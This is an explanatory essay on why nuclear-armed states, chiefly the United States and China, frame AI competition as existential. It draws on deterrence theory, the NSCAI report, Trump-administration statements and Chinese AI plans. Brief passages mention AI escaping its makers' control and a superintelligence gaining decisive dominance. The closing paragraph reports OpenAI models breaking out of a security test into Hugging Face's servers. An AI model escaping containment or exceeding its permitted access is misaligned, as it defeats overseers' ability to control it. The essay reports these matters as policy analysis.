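# Why nuclear-armed states still treat AI competition as existential

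## Why should a secure nuclear arsenal make AI leadership less urgent?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that in January 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and China had about 620. Neither country could try to conquer the other without putting its own cities at risk. Officials in both nevertheless describe AI as a contest that their country must not lose.

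According to one influential view of nuclear weapons, if a state can answer any attack with ruinous retaliation, its rivals cannot overrun it, however rich or inventive they become. Falling behind in a technology should then be a disappointment rather than a mortal danger, so it is odd that nuclear-armed states treat AI competition as existential. How far this reasoning applies to AI depends partly on the kind of arsenal a state has.

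### The secure second strike

A state has a secure second strike when it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. An enemy that could destroy the state's arsenal on the ground would be tempted to strike first, but a survivable arsenal removes that temptation because retaliation would still follow. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Stephen Walt describes this as protection by deterrence instead of direct defence, with the state threatening to make an aggressor's losses outweigh the gains rather than holding a line at its border.

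To retaliate, a state needs weapons that survive, an order that reaches them, and warheads that get past the attacker's defences. Survival has required the most ingenuity, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained the main methods in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so hunters have to listen for them in a noisy ocean that distorts sound. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, hide under bridges or in tunnels, and seldom stay anywhere for long. The United States does not, because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would never accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Silos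 are fixed shafts that satellites can see, so they are protected by thick concrete and by their large number, since an attacker has to hit every one.

The number of warheads is therefore a poor guide to safety. A thousand bombs at one airfield provide less security than fifty on a submarine that nobody can locate. In Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on the nuclear theorist Robert Jervis, the political scientist Charles Glaser estimates that a retaliating state must be able to destroy between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down its enemy's society. Suppose 50 warheads would be enough. A state with N warheads then keeps its second strike unless the attacker destroys more than 1 − 50/N of them. For 100 warheads that share is 50 per cent; for 400 it is 87.5 per cent; for 1,770, the number the United States deploys, it is about 97 per cent. The first few hundred warheads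 therefore add much more security than the next thousand. The attacker's task is even harder when many warheads are carried together on a hidden submarine. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine could carry as many as 200, so missing one could undo the whole attack.

### How secure the two arsenals are

Few analysts doubt that the United States could retaliate after a nuclear attack. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists roughly 970 deployed warheads on submarine-launched missiles, 400 on land-based intercontinental missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe. Even if an enemy destroyed every silo and runway, the submarines at sea could still strike back.

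China's case is less simple because it has dug many new missile silos but keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, separately from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts about 350 silos dug in recent years, 320 of them in three desert fields in the north. It estimates that over 300 of China's intercontinental launchers may now have missiles, which together could deliver a little over 400 warheads. It also estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026.

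China would probably have time to fit its stored warheads to missiles, because a nuclear attack would be likely to follow weeks of rising tension or a conventional war. Kristensen and colleagues also judge that no adversary could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain ranges.

It is unclear how many of China's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Its six missile submarines are noisy. By one estimate, the first of the class was two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest American or Russian boats. Even their newest missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. In early 2024, the press reported that American intelligence had found that corruption had left some silos with lids that would not open properly, though China seems to have repaired them since. Xi Jinping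 has also purged the commanders of the force that operates the land-based missiles.

Being able to land at least some missiles in retaliation is not obviously the same as being able to inflict unacceptable damage, and much of the disagreement about China is over that difference. Ten warheads on ten American cities would be a catastrophe without precedent, and many strategists think the prospect of far fewer would deter any president. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews the work of two critics, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who set a higher standard, a force that no conceivable disarming strike could destroy. They argue that a smaller force deters well in peacetime but becomes a prime target once a war has started, and they apply this to China's historically small arsenal. Glaser notes a debate in the United States over whether to try to deny China an assured ability to retaliate, which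 presupposes that China's ability is still in question. The more common judgement is that China can already retaliate, and its margin is growing.

US estimates of China's nuclear arsenal have been both too high and too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, complains that official figures are too low and quotes the then head of US Strategic Command saying in 2025 that China had outpaced every earlier estimate. But in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

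### Nuclear revolution theory and what it implies for AI

In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military's chief purpose had so far been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Jervis developed this idea into a full theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, drew some of its boldest conclusions. According to nuclear revolution theory, mutual second-strike forces make victory impossible and so remove most reasons for great-power competition. Jervis insisted that mutual assured destruction, or MAD, "is a fact, not a policy," meaning that two governments with secure second strikes live under it whether or not their war plans reflect it.

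In Avey's account of the theory, the winner of a war before 1945 could hope to come out of it fairly intact. Once both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the loser can still destroy the winner's society, so extra weapons do not bring victory and arms racing loses its point. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz as saying that "force comparisons are irrelevant" if nobody can count on a disarming attack.

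A secure nuclear arsenal also softens economic rivalry by removing the threat of conquest. A state used to have cause to fear a neighbour that grew faster, because the neighbour could use its wealth to build an army and conquer it. Without that threat, relative gains (who benefits more from a bargain) matter less than whether a state benefits at all. Preventive war, begun now for fear of a stronger enemy later, also loses its rationale, and allies and strategic territory no longer tip the balance. Crises should become rare, since their outcome depends on resolve and the side defending the status quo usually has more of it. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), Waltz wrote that nuclear weapons offer "security at reasonable cost."

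These writers were not thinking about AI, but their argument extends to it fairly easily. If AI let the American economy grow at twice the Chinese rate and made American conventional forces far better than China's, Beijing would lose markets, prestige and diplomatic weight, perhaps a great deal of each. But it could still destroy American cities, so Washington could not dictate terms on anything for which Beijing would risk nuclear war. The same holds with the countries reversed. By this reasoning, a country that falls behind in AI loses money and influence but survives.

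If this reasoning is right, neither government should need the best military AI for its own sake. Each should be willing to trade chips or share research when it gains from doing so, even if the other gains more. Neither should consider striking the other's data centres to stop it pulling ahead, or treat the countries that make advanced chips as vital to its own survival.

Russia gives the argument some support. Winter-Levy observed that the American economy is around 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Moscow cares about most. Waltz similarly argued in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that much weaker states cannot hold off the United States with conventional defences, and that only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from imposing its will on them. If gaps that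 wide do not make a nuclear-armed state conquerable, an ordinary lead in AI should not either.

The theory does not imply that states can ignore AI, however. Glaser takes it to mean that when two rich, capable states each respond to the other's advances, both keep their ability to retaliate and neither has to compete very hard. A state that stopped responding could lose that ability. He adds that the theory would predict more intense competition if effective defences might arrive within a few decades. So a government that fully accepted the theory could still spend heavily on AI to hide its submarines or protect its communications. It would have no reason to think that coming second in AI would be fatal unless AI could itself disarm a nuclear power. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that whether AI can do this will determine how high the stakes of AI competition are.

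The word "should" is also ambiguous, since it can express advice or a forecast. Avey notes that defenders of the theory often offered it as advice to governments. Critics have pointed out how fiercely the superpowers competed during the Cold War, which is a bigger problem for the theory as a forecast than as advice. A state that races for AI leadership does not by itself refute the theory, because it may be making a mistake or may have a reason that the theory leaves out.

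### Four meanings of "existential"

One reason nuclear-armed states still treat AI competition as existential may be what their leaders want to preserve. Calling the competition existential means saying that its outcome will decide whether a state, its regime, its way of life or humanity survives, and a nuclear arsenal does not protect all four equally.

A secure nuclear arsenal is best at protecting the state itself, because an enemy that tries to seize its territory or end its independence invites nuclear retaliation. Winter-Levy describes an upper limit on coercion: a rival can press a nuclear-armed state hard on many matters, but the danger of escalation becomes too great when the state's territorial integrity or the survival of its government is at stake.

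A regime, meaning the party or group that governs, gets only part of this protection. Nuclear weapons deter foreigners from overthrowing it by force, but they don't protect it from its own citizens, a split among its leaders or a long economic slump. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke apart in 1991. The Pentagon, in a passage that Kristensen and colleagues quote, thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the survival of Communist Party rule. In that case, the regime would fear that defeat abroad could bring it down at home. A ruling party that expected technological backwardness to have the same effect would get little reassurance from its nuclear weapons.

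It is even harder to defend a way of life with nuclear weapons, especially when the phrase means primacy, a country's place at the top of the international order. An arsenal can keep out an occupying army that would impose new institutions, but it cannot preserve market share, alliances or the power to set technical standards. Britain, for example, tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and gave up most of its empire over the next two decades.

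Deterrence works on a decision-maker who has something to lose and can weigh a threat. It does not protect humanity from an accident or from an AI system that has escaped its makers' control, and nuclear weapons could themselves cause a global catastrophe.

The theory therefore applies most directly to claims about national survival. A leader who is concerned with primacy can accept every step in the argument and still badly want to win the AI competition.

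### Perceived pressure, structural pressure and delegation

In a security dilemma, even a government that wants only to be safe may end up competing, because the steps it takes to protect itself make another state less safe and prompt that state to respond. China's silos are a fair example. Kristensen and colleagues list protection against a first strike among the probable motives for building them, but the silos also enlarge the force that American planners must account for. Nina Tannenwald, writing in the same roundtable as Glaser, explains that secure second-strike forces should ease this dilemma or even eliminate it, but she finds that it persists more than it should.

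Perceived pressure is pressure to compete that comes from leaders' beliefs about a rival and about the consequences of falling behind. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports the view of Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, that the recent buildup came largely from Beijing's belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Leaders acting on this belief build more warheads whether or not it is correct.

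Structural pressure doesn't depend on what leaders believe, because states that hold back actually lose security, wealth or influence. Winter-Levy recalled that at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were louder than American ones and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. This tracking made the submarines less safe whether or not anyone in Moscow knew about it.

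In practice, military reasons for seeking superiority are hard to separate from reasons based on perception. Jervis noticed that American planners could think nuclear superiority militarily useless and still want it because the Soviets might take it seriously. He called such arguments "self-perpetuating". One rough test is whether the pressure would vanish if both sides stopped believing that superiority mattered. Pressure based only on perception would, but a country with noisy submarines would still have reason to worry because they would remain easier to detect.

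The same distinction applies to delegation, which means letting an AI system make all or part of a decision that a person used to make. A government might delegate because it believes its rival is about to, or because commanders who wait for human judgement really do lose. A modest example is software that decides which missile is due for maintenance, as a technician once did. Kristensen and Korda report that AI in nuclear command systems is generally assumed to do mostly this kind of work, along with training simulators and routine monitoring, and not yet to extend to targeting, crisis advice or launch authority.

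## What do American strategy documents and leaders say is at stake?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president on what AI would mean for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The other 13 commissioners were technologists, academics, former officials and executives, including people from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon (VentureBeat, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*). The commission unanimously approved its final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021 (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021). Defense One (2021) called the 756-page report one of the most comprehensive documents ever written on AI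 competitiveness.

NSCAI's *Final Report* has two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era," is about enemies who could use AI to hurt Americans through cyber attacks, disinformation, drones or faster armed forces. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition," is about a rival that could overtake the United States in talent, chips and research. A nuclear arsenal gives an enemy a strong reason not to carry an attack too far, but it doesn't help the United States keep engineers or attract chip factories.

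### Leadership, prosperity and democracy

Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, wrote that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They welcomed racing alongside partners towards goals such as new vaccines, but they wrote of the competition with China, "we must win." They believed China already equalled the United States in many areas of AI and led in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to become the world leader within a decade. They wanted to win for the sake of American prosperity, security and welfare. Their demand to win is more absolute than these reasons, because a country can lose much of all three and still exist.

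The commissioners were more specific in the executive summary about what the country could lose. They wrote that America's technological predominance, which they called the backbone of its economic and military power, was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. This claim is about primacy, which falls under "way of life" in the four meanings of "existential".

*A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of the NSCAI's report, connects AI to the country's place in the world. It argues that the nation with the most resilient and productive economic base "will be best positioned to ..." AI matters in this argument mainly because it strengthens an economy, and a strong economy makes leadership more likely, so a country that falls behind risks losing rank. Neither step is certain, and the chapter claims only that the winner would be "best positioned" to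 lead.

In the same chapter, after describing China's research papers, start-ups and telecoms networks, the commissioners added that none of this would trouble them as a matter of national security if China did not have an authoritarian one-party government that threatens American interests. Their alarm therefore came from a judgement about who was catching up. The pressure was at least partly perceived, because a different reading of Beijing's intentions would reduce it.

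Schmidt and Work also described a "values competition." They pointed to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad, and warned against assuming that technology will strengthen democracy. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) explains how a Chinese lead could affect people elsewhere. A company with more users collects more data, which it uses to train better algorithms and offer a better service. This attracts still more users, until a few platforms dominate the market. If those platforms are Chinese, the commissioners argued, Beijing can harvest their users' data, extend parts of its domestic system of control abroad and gain more power to coerce other countries.

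This is again a claim about a way of life, but how coming second in AI would threaten it is less certain than the commissioners' language suggests. The July 2025 Axios analysis *AI's global race in the dark* predicted that differences of language and culture would stop the United States and its allies from simply switching to Chinese suppliers, even if Chinese AI were better. TikTok's success with American teenagers gives reason to doubt this. But the commissioners noted in the draft that more than half of the world's advanced democracies already used AI for surveillance, and they expected the rules governing the technology to matter more than its sophistication. If so, a country's position in the AI race would not by itself determine whether it stayed free.

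The spending that Schmidt and Work recommended in their chairs' letter also suggests how high they thought the stakes were. They proposed $40 billion for federal AI research and development, which they called "a modest down payment," and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years. They compared this with the $10 billion that President Eisenhower and Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, worth $96 billion in 2021. They suggested perhaps another $35 billion to revive American chip-making, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. These requests are an imperfect measure of their fears, since a commission asks for what it thinks Congress might approve. Still, the $40 billion was small relative to the Pentagon's budget of about $700 billion a year, and less than half of the highway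 commitment in 2021 dollars.

### Why the commissioners thought the armed forces could not wait

The report's warnings are strongest in its military half. The commissioners wrote in the executive summary that defending without AI against AI-equipped enemies who operate "at machine speeds" is "an invitation to disaster." They were concerned about cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missile attacks, and thought the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

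The January draft explains the reasoning more fully. AI shortens decision time from minutes to seconds and lets an attacker do far more at once. A human defender might then face many machines that together make thousands of manoeuvres per second, some at hypersonic speed. No person can keep track of that, but software can run in many places at the same time, so the defender has to let machines make some of the choices that people used to make.

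If human defenders are too slow to counter attacks at machine speed, states face structural pressure to delegate decisions to machines. But the commissioners offered little evidence for this premise. They cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) against Armenia in 2020 to show that autonomous weapons were spreading, but the example doesn't show that human defenders were too slow. The claim is most convincing for tasks in which speed decides the result, such as stopping a missile seconds before it hits a ship, and much less convincing for deciding whether to fight at all. The commissioners may have noticed this problem. Their draft's warning about disaster covered any "AI-capable" adversary, and they added the words about machine speed only in the final version.

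The commissioners also wanted to delegate less to machines than the warning might suggest. NSCAI's third chapter, *AI and Warfare*, describes how armed forces usually find and hit a target, with data passing from a sensor through a series of people to a ship, aircraft or gun that can fire. The commissioners expected AI to automate some of these steps. They accepted that people would hand over increasingly complex tasks but wanted a "human-centric approach" to remain the standard for the foreseeable future, with machines working within a commander's intent. The draft quotes a basketball coach's advice to be quick without hurrying, and describes some current AI systems as "narrow and brittle."

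NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter, acknowledged that competition could make this caution difficult. If success in battle came to depend on AI, states might feel pressure to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react quickly, leaving people less time to supervise them. The commissioners still opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that nobody could verify it and that Russia and China would probably not keep a promise to observe it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified unintended escalation as the only area where the commissioners expressed concern about the rapid spread of military AI.

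The examples suggest that the "disaster" would be sunk ships, disabled networks and perhaps a lost war in the western Pacific. Any of these would be grave, and a lost war could end American primacy in Asia. But none would threaten the survival of the United States unless AI could also disarm it, and the commissioners did not argue that it could. Their argument is strongest for attacks too small to justify a nuclear reply. If a drone swarm sank two destroyers, few people would believe an American threat to destroy Chinese cities in return, so the navy would need some other defence.

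### What the commissioners wrote about survival and deterrence

The words "existential," "survival," "deterrence" and "second strike" do not appear where the commissioners stated the stakes and discussed war with other great powers: the chairs' letter, the executive summary, the fourth chapter, and the commission's web summaries of the third and ninth chapters. The nearest phrase is in the report's introduction, quoted by Defense One, where the commissioners write that AI should change how the country defends itself and how it can "deter adversaries." That could mean conventional deterrence as easily as nuclear.

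The fourth chapter discusses nuclear weapons as a danger that AI might make worse. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, partly because this might calm rivals who feared a surprise attack planned with AI. They did not ask in any of these passages whether America's own arsenal limits how much it could lose by falling behind in AI.

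They may have had no need to ask, because a nuclear arsenal cannot prevent most of the losses they feared. They may also have left nuclear strategy to the Pentagon, which reviews it separately. Either way, the report is poor evidence that American strategists stopped trusting their nuclear weapons once AI arrived.

The commissioners also did not suggest that losing the competition would bring down a particular government. Their worry about foreign interference in American democracy was about the political system, which outlasts any party in office.

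### How far the commissioners wanted to work with China

The commissioners also wanted to keep cooperating with China on AI, which is hard to square with a fight for survival. In the ninth chapter they wrote that to win, the United States first had to organise the competition from the White House and settle the principles for "continued cooperation with competitors." They described the ties between American and Chinese researchers and companies as deep and often beneficial to both sides, and they thought the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce." Instead they proposed "targeted disentanglement" in sectors that matter most to national security.

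They recommended regular high-level talks with Beijing on science and technology, with joint work on problems such as climate change and natural disasters. Talks about AI weapons and crises would be held in a different forum. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), which turns the recommendations into detailed instructions, explains that the separation would protect the military talks from changes in the wider relationship.

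The commissioners were willing to let both countries gain from basic research, as nuclear revolution theory would recommend, but they wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead" of China in advanced chips and to coordinate with allies on controlling exports of the machines that make them. A deal that improved both countries' chips would fall short of that goal if it narrowed the gap. The commissioners had a military reason for treating chips differently, since they regarded them as the foundation of defence systems as well as of the economy, but they did not explain why the minimum lead should be two generations rather than one.

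### From a broad lead to a single prize

The commissioners did not think a country could win the AI competition once and for all. They wrote in the executive summary that AI was not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber and that the competition was "not like the space race to the moon." They expected the benefits to come from thousands of applications, many of which would spread quickly to other states and even to criminals. A country that falls behind in such a contest can catch up.

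Near the end of the executive summary, the commissioners wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages," which suggests a different view. They had written only that whoever put AI developments to use first would have the advantage in the corresponding passage of the January draft. If each advance makes the next one easier, a small lead can grow into a large one, and it becomes harder for those behind to catch up.

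After the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. SCSP's *What Does Winning Look Like?* summarises the organisation's 2022 description of defeat, in which China dominates the economy of the future, captures trillions of dollars from new technologies and spreads its technological influence worldwide, while authoritarianism gains the upper hand. This description is much more vivid than anything in the chairs' letter, but the losses are mostly the ones the commissioners had feared: wealth, influence and a world friendly to democracy.

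In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body that Congress created, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). It also wanted the programme to have the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. NSCAI had recommended many investments across a broad field, but this commission proposed a crash programme to obtain one technology before anyone else.

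This strengthened the language, and it also raised the stakes for anyone who accepts a further argument. AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people, and superintelligence might give the first state to have it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If so, the survival of nuclear-armed states would be in question, because the dominant state might find a way to disarm them. The recommendation sets the goal without establishing any of these steps. It also assumes a race, though there may be only one serious competitor, since Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

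The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less encouraging than it sounds. The United States built the atomic bomb first, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. As Axios recalled, the costly stalemate that followed lasted for decades and more than once brought the world close to catastrophe.

### What Trump and other leaders have added

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, a comparison NSCAI had rejected four years earlier. At an event that week, President Donald Trump said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it," Axios reported.

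Apart from the word "dominance," these stakes were familiar from NSCAI's 2021 report, which included standards, economic benefits and military advantage. The plan also proposed exporting American chips, models and software to friendly countries so that they would not depend on China, which is close to NSCAI's worry about platforms. The remedies differed more. NSCAI had asked for a more active government and more federal money for research, while the Trump administration promised, in words that Rendall and colleagues quote, to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers." That November, Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, and the order compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose was to speed up discovery in fields such as energy and materials, not to acquire AGI before China.

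Axios objected that the race had no clear prize or finish line. Building an atomic bomb before Hitler and putting a man on the moon were goals that anyone could recognise once they were reached, but experts disagree even about which of two AI models is smarter. This is a good objection to the idea of a race that ends, but a weaker one to NSCAI's picture of a long competition for markets and military advantage, which doesn't need a finish line.

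Some leaders have described greater dangers. In January 2025, days before he left office as Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan warned in an interview with Axios that the next few years would decide both whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. His warning about catastrophe concerns all of humanity, which no country can protect by winning. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would itself make a loss of human control more likely, so the danger to humanity becomes a reason to slow down.

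Vice President JD Vance came closer to a claim about national survival. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI if America paused and China did not. Taken literally, that would be a loss of independence, which a secure second strike should prevent. The remark makes more sense as a fear of depending on a rival's technology, or as a belief that sufficiently advanced AI could overcome deterrence, but Vance did not say which he meant.

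By September 2026 Trump had reduced the argument to a slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote from the *New York Times*. The slogan doesn't specify whether the winner gets an election, a market or the whole future, and this vagueness makes the stakes sound larger than anything NSCAI wrote. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was more specific in 2017, when he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Trump also insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there, which does little to persuade people that the country is in mortal danger.

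Presidents' language about AI became much stronger between 2021 and 2026, but the losses they described stayed largely the same. Warnings of greater losses came mainly from people who expected AGI or superintelligence to give one country lasting dominance. A president who talks of winning everything can sound as if he shares that expectation when he may only want American companies to sell more AI.

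The Trump administration's 2025 National Security Strategy puts "the continued survival and safety of the United States" first among the country's aims (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). Next comes protecting its people, territory, economy and way of life from military attack and hostile foreign influence. The same list later includes having the world's most robust nuclear deterrent. AI appears further on, separately from the aim of survival, among the technologies in which the administration wanted American standards to lead the world.

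## What do Chinese strategy documents and leaders say is at stake?

Unlike the American commissioners, who wrote about a lead their country might lose, Chinese planners started from behind. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In it, the council acknowledged that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017) is a full English translation by four specialists.

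### What the 2017 plan promises

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls for seizing a "major strategic opportunity" and building "China's first-mover advantage." The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) also wrote of first-mover advantages four years later. The Chinese plan does not suggest that the first mover would stay ahead permanently, and it lists first-mover advantage alongside ordinary aims such as commercialising research and sharing open-source software.

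China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan uses its strongest language about rivalry in a paragraph on international competition. It says that the major developed countries have made AI a national strategy, that China's own security situation has become more complex, and that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative," which roughly means gaining the freedom to set the terms of a contest instead of reacting to others. The plan names no rival. Much of the pressure it describes was perceived, because it was inferred from what other governments were planning. The plan also added to the same pressure in Washington, where the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence later treated China's ambition to lead as a cause for alarm.

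The plan's measurable targets are for the size of an industry, in renminbi (RMB), China's currency.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

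To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 21 per cent a year for ten years. The planners expected related industries to be ten times as large as the core by 2030, so they saw most of the value outside the companies that build AI. The 2025 and 2030 goals list national defence as one of several fields of use but set no figure for it.

Only one of the plan's six main tasks is military. It calls for "military-civilian integration," in which the armed forces and civilian laboratories share research, and takes up about 160 words of the translation, or 1 to 2 per cent. The task on building a "smart economy" is roughly nine times as long. Adding the passages on competition, policing, social stability and security checks for AI products brings the total to about a tenth of the text at most, even on a generous count. Nearly all the rest is about growth, broadly defined to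 include research, talent, industry, infrastructure and public services. Length is only a rough guide to priorities, because one paragraph can direct a large military budget.

### What the planners feared

The planners did not mention military defeat or a vulnerable nuclear arsenal. The word "nuclear" occurs once in the plan, in a proposal for software to help keep nuclear power stations safe. These omissions prove little about what Chinese generals thought, because they did not lead the drafting. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, concluded in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* that the Ministry of Science and Technology and its allied agencies, whose influence was waning, had driven the plan and linked AI to nearly every programme they ran.

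Technological dependence was a clearer worry. The planners listed what China lacked, including original theory, chips, software and materials, and wrote that it had far too few leading researchers. According to Creemers and colleagues, Chinese leaders also saw reliance on foreign technology as a security risk. The planners wanted to reduce this dependence partly by having Chinese companies buy foreign firms and open research centres abroad.

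The planners also tied AI to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation," the Communist Party's name for restoring China's wealth and standing. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, trace this story to the "century of humiliation," when foreign powers defeated and exploited China between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. Readers who know that history may well associate technological backwardness with invasion. Nuclear revolution theory implies that this association is out of date, since any country that attacked China as Britain did in the Opium Wars would now risk nuclear retaliation. But the memory could still make falling behind feel more dangerous than it is. The planners did not link backwardness to invasion themselves. They wrote that AI would serve rejuvenation, but never that China would fail to achieve it without AI.

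The third fear was of disorder at home. The planners hoped that AI would let officials promptly notice changes in "group cognition" and psychology, and they called its role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. They also warned that AI could disrupt employment and affect economic security and stability. For a ruling party, such statements about stability come close to a claim about survival, although the planners did not write that the party might fall.

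Rogier Creemers, lead author of the translators' analysis, compared the plan to a list for Santa Claus rather than to the American moon landing, which had a single clear objective. He said some phrases were included only to soothe parts of the bureaucracy. He thought the plan's main purpose was to solve domestic problems, such as the rising cost of healthcare for an ageing population, and that it was a mistake to read it as a bid for world domination. He also thought it was a mistake to dismiss it as paperwork, because officials had used political capital on it and would put considerable resources behind it.

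### "Intelligentized" warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has its own reasons to want AI. Elsa Kania, who wrote the defence section of the analysis by Creemers and colleagues, explained that China's leaders wanted to go beyond "informatization," the spread of computers and networks, to "intelligentization," the use of AI throughout society, government and the military. In "intelligentized" warfare, AI would improve weapons and other equipment and also help commanders make decisions. The 2017 plan also mentions "military deduction," which English readers may not recognise as a literal translation of a Chinese term for wargaming and simulation.

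Kania thought that such warfare might change the basis of military power. A country with weaker ships and aircraft could gain more from that change than from copying its rival's existing forces, which gives China a military reason to seek an early lead. But she noted that adapting civilian breakthroughs for military use might not be straightforward. Writing in 2017 as an outside observer, she described what the PLA hoped to do rather than what it could do. Her account does not suggest that Chinese officers expected AI to expose their country to a disarming nuclear strike.

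Nine years later, Qing Yuan (2026) described some of the same tools as a danger in *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan warned that intelligent command systems shorten the time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily make a conflict escalate fast. NSCAI's commissioners had reached a similar view of the danger. Qing Yuan added that international law had not caught up, but did not propose that the PLA give up such systems.

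### From AI Plus to the *Qiushi* essay

Civilian policy still emphasises putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" initiative aims to spread the technology through existing activities. In education, for example, it calls for building AI into every part of teaching (Huang, 2026). Klaassen and McDonald write that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure, citing 18 fully automated port terminals and another 27 under construction. China's current five-year plan runs to 2030, the deadline for the last of the 2017 targets.

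Xi Jinping spoke more about risk at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and how to keep decisions safe when algorithms take part in them. According to Qing Yuan, he then made four proposals: open cooperation and innovation, greater awareness of risk so that AI stays safe and controllable, exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. These are broad enough to support faster development or stricter control. Such signals are hard to interpret. One contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert reactions, discussed reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models, and could not tell whether officials feared dangerous AI or losing valuable know-how.

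A week after the speech, the *Qiushi* website published Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Slips out of Control?* (2026). Zhong was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He treated loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's light regulation for the incident. But he insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer, and he criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that it held back innovation.

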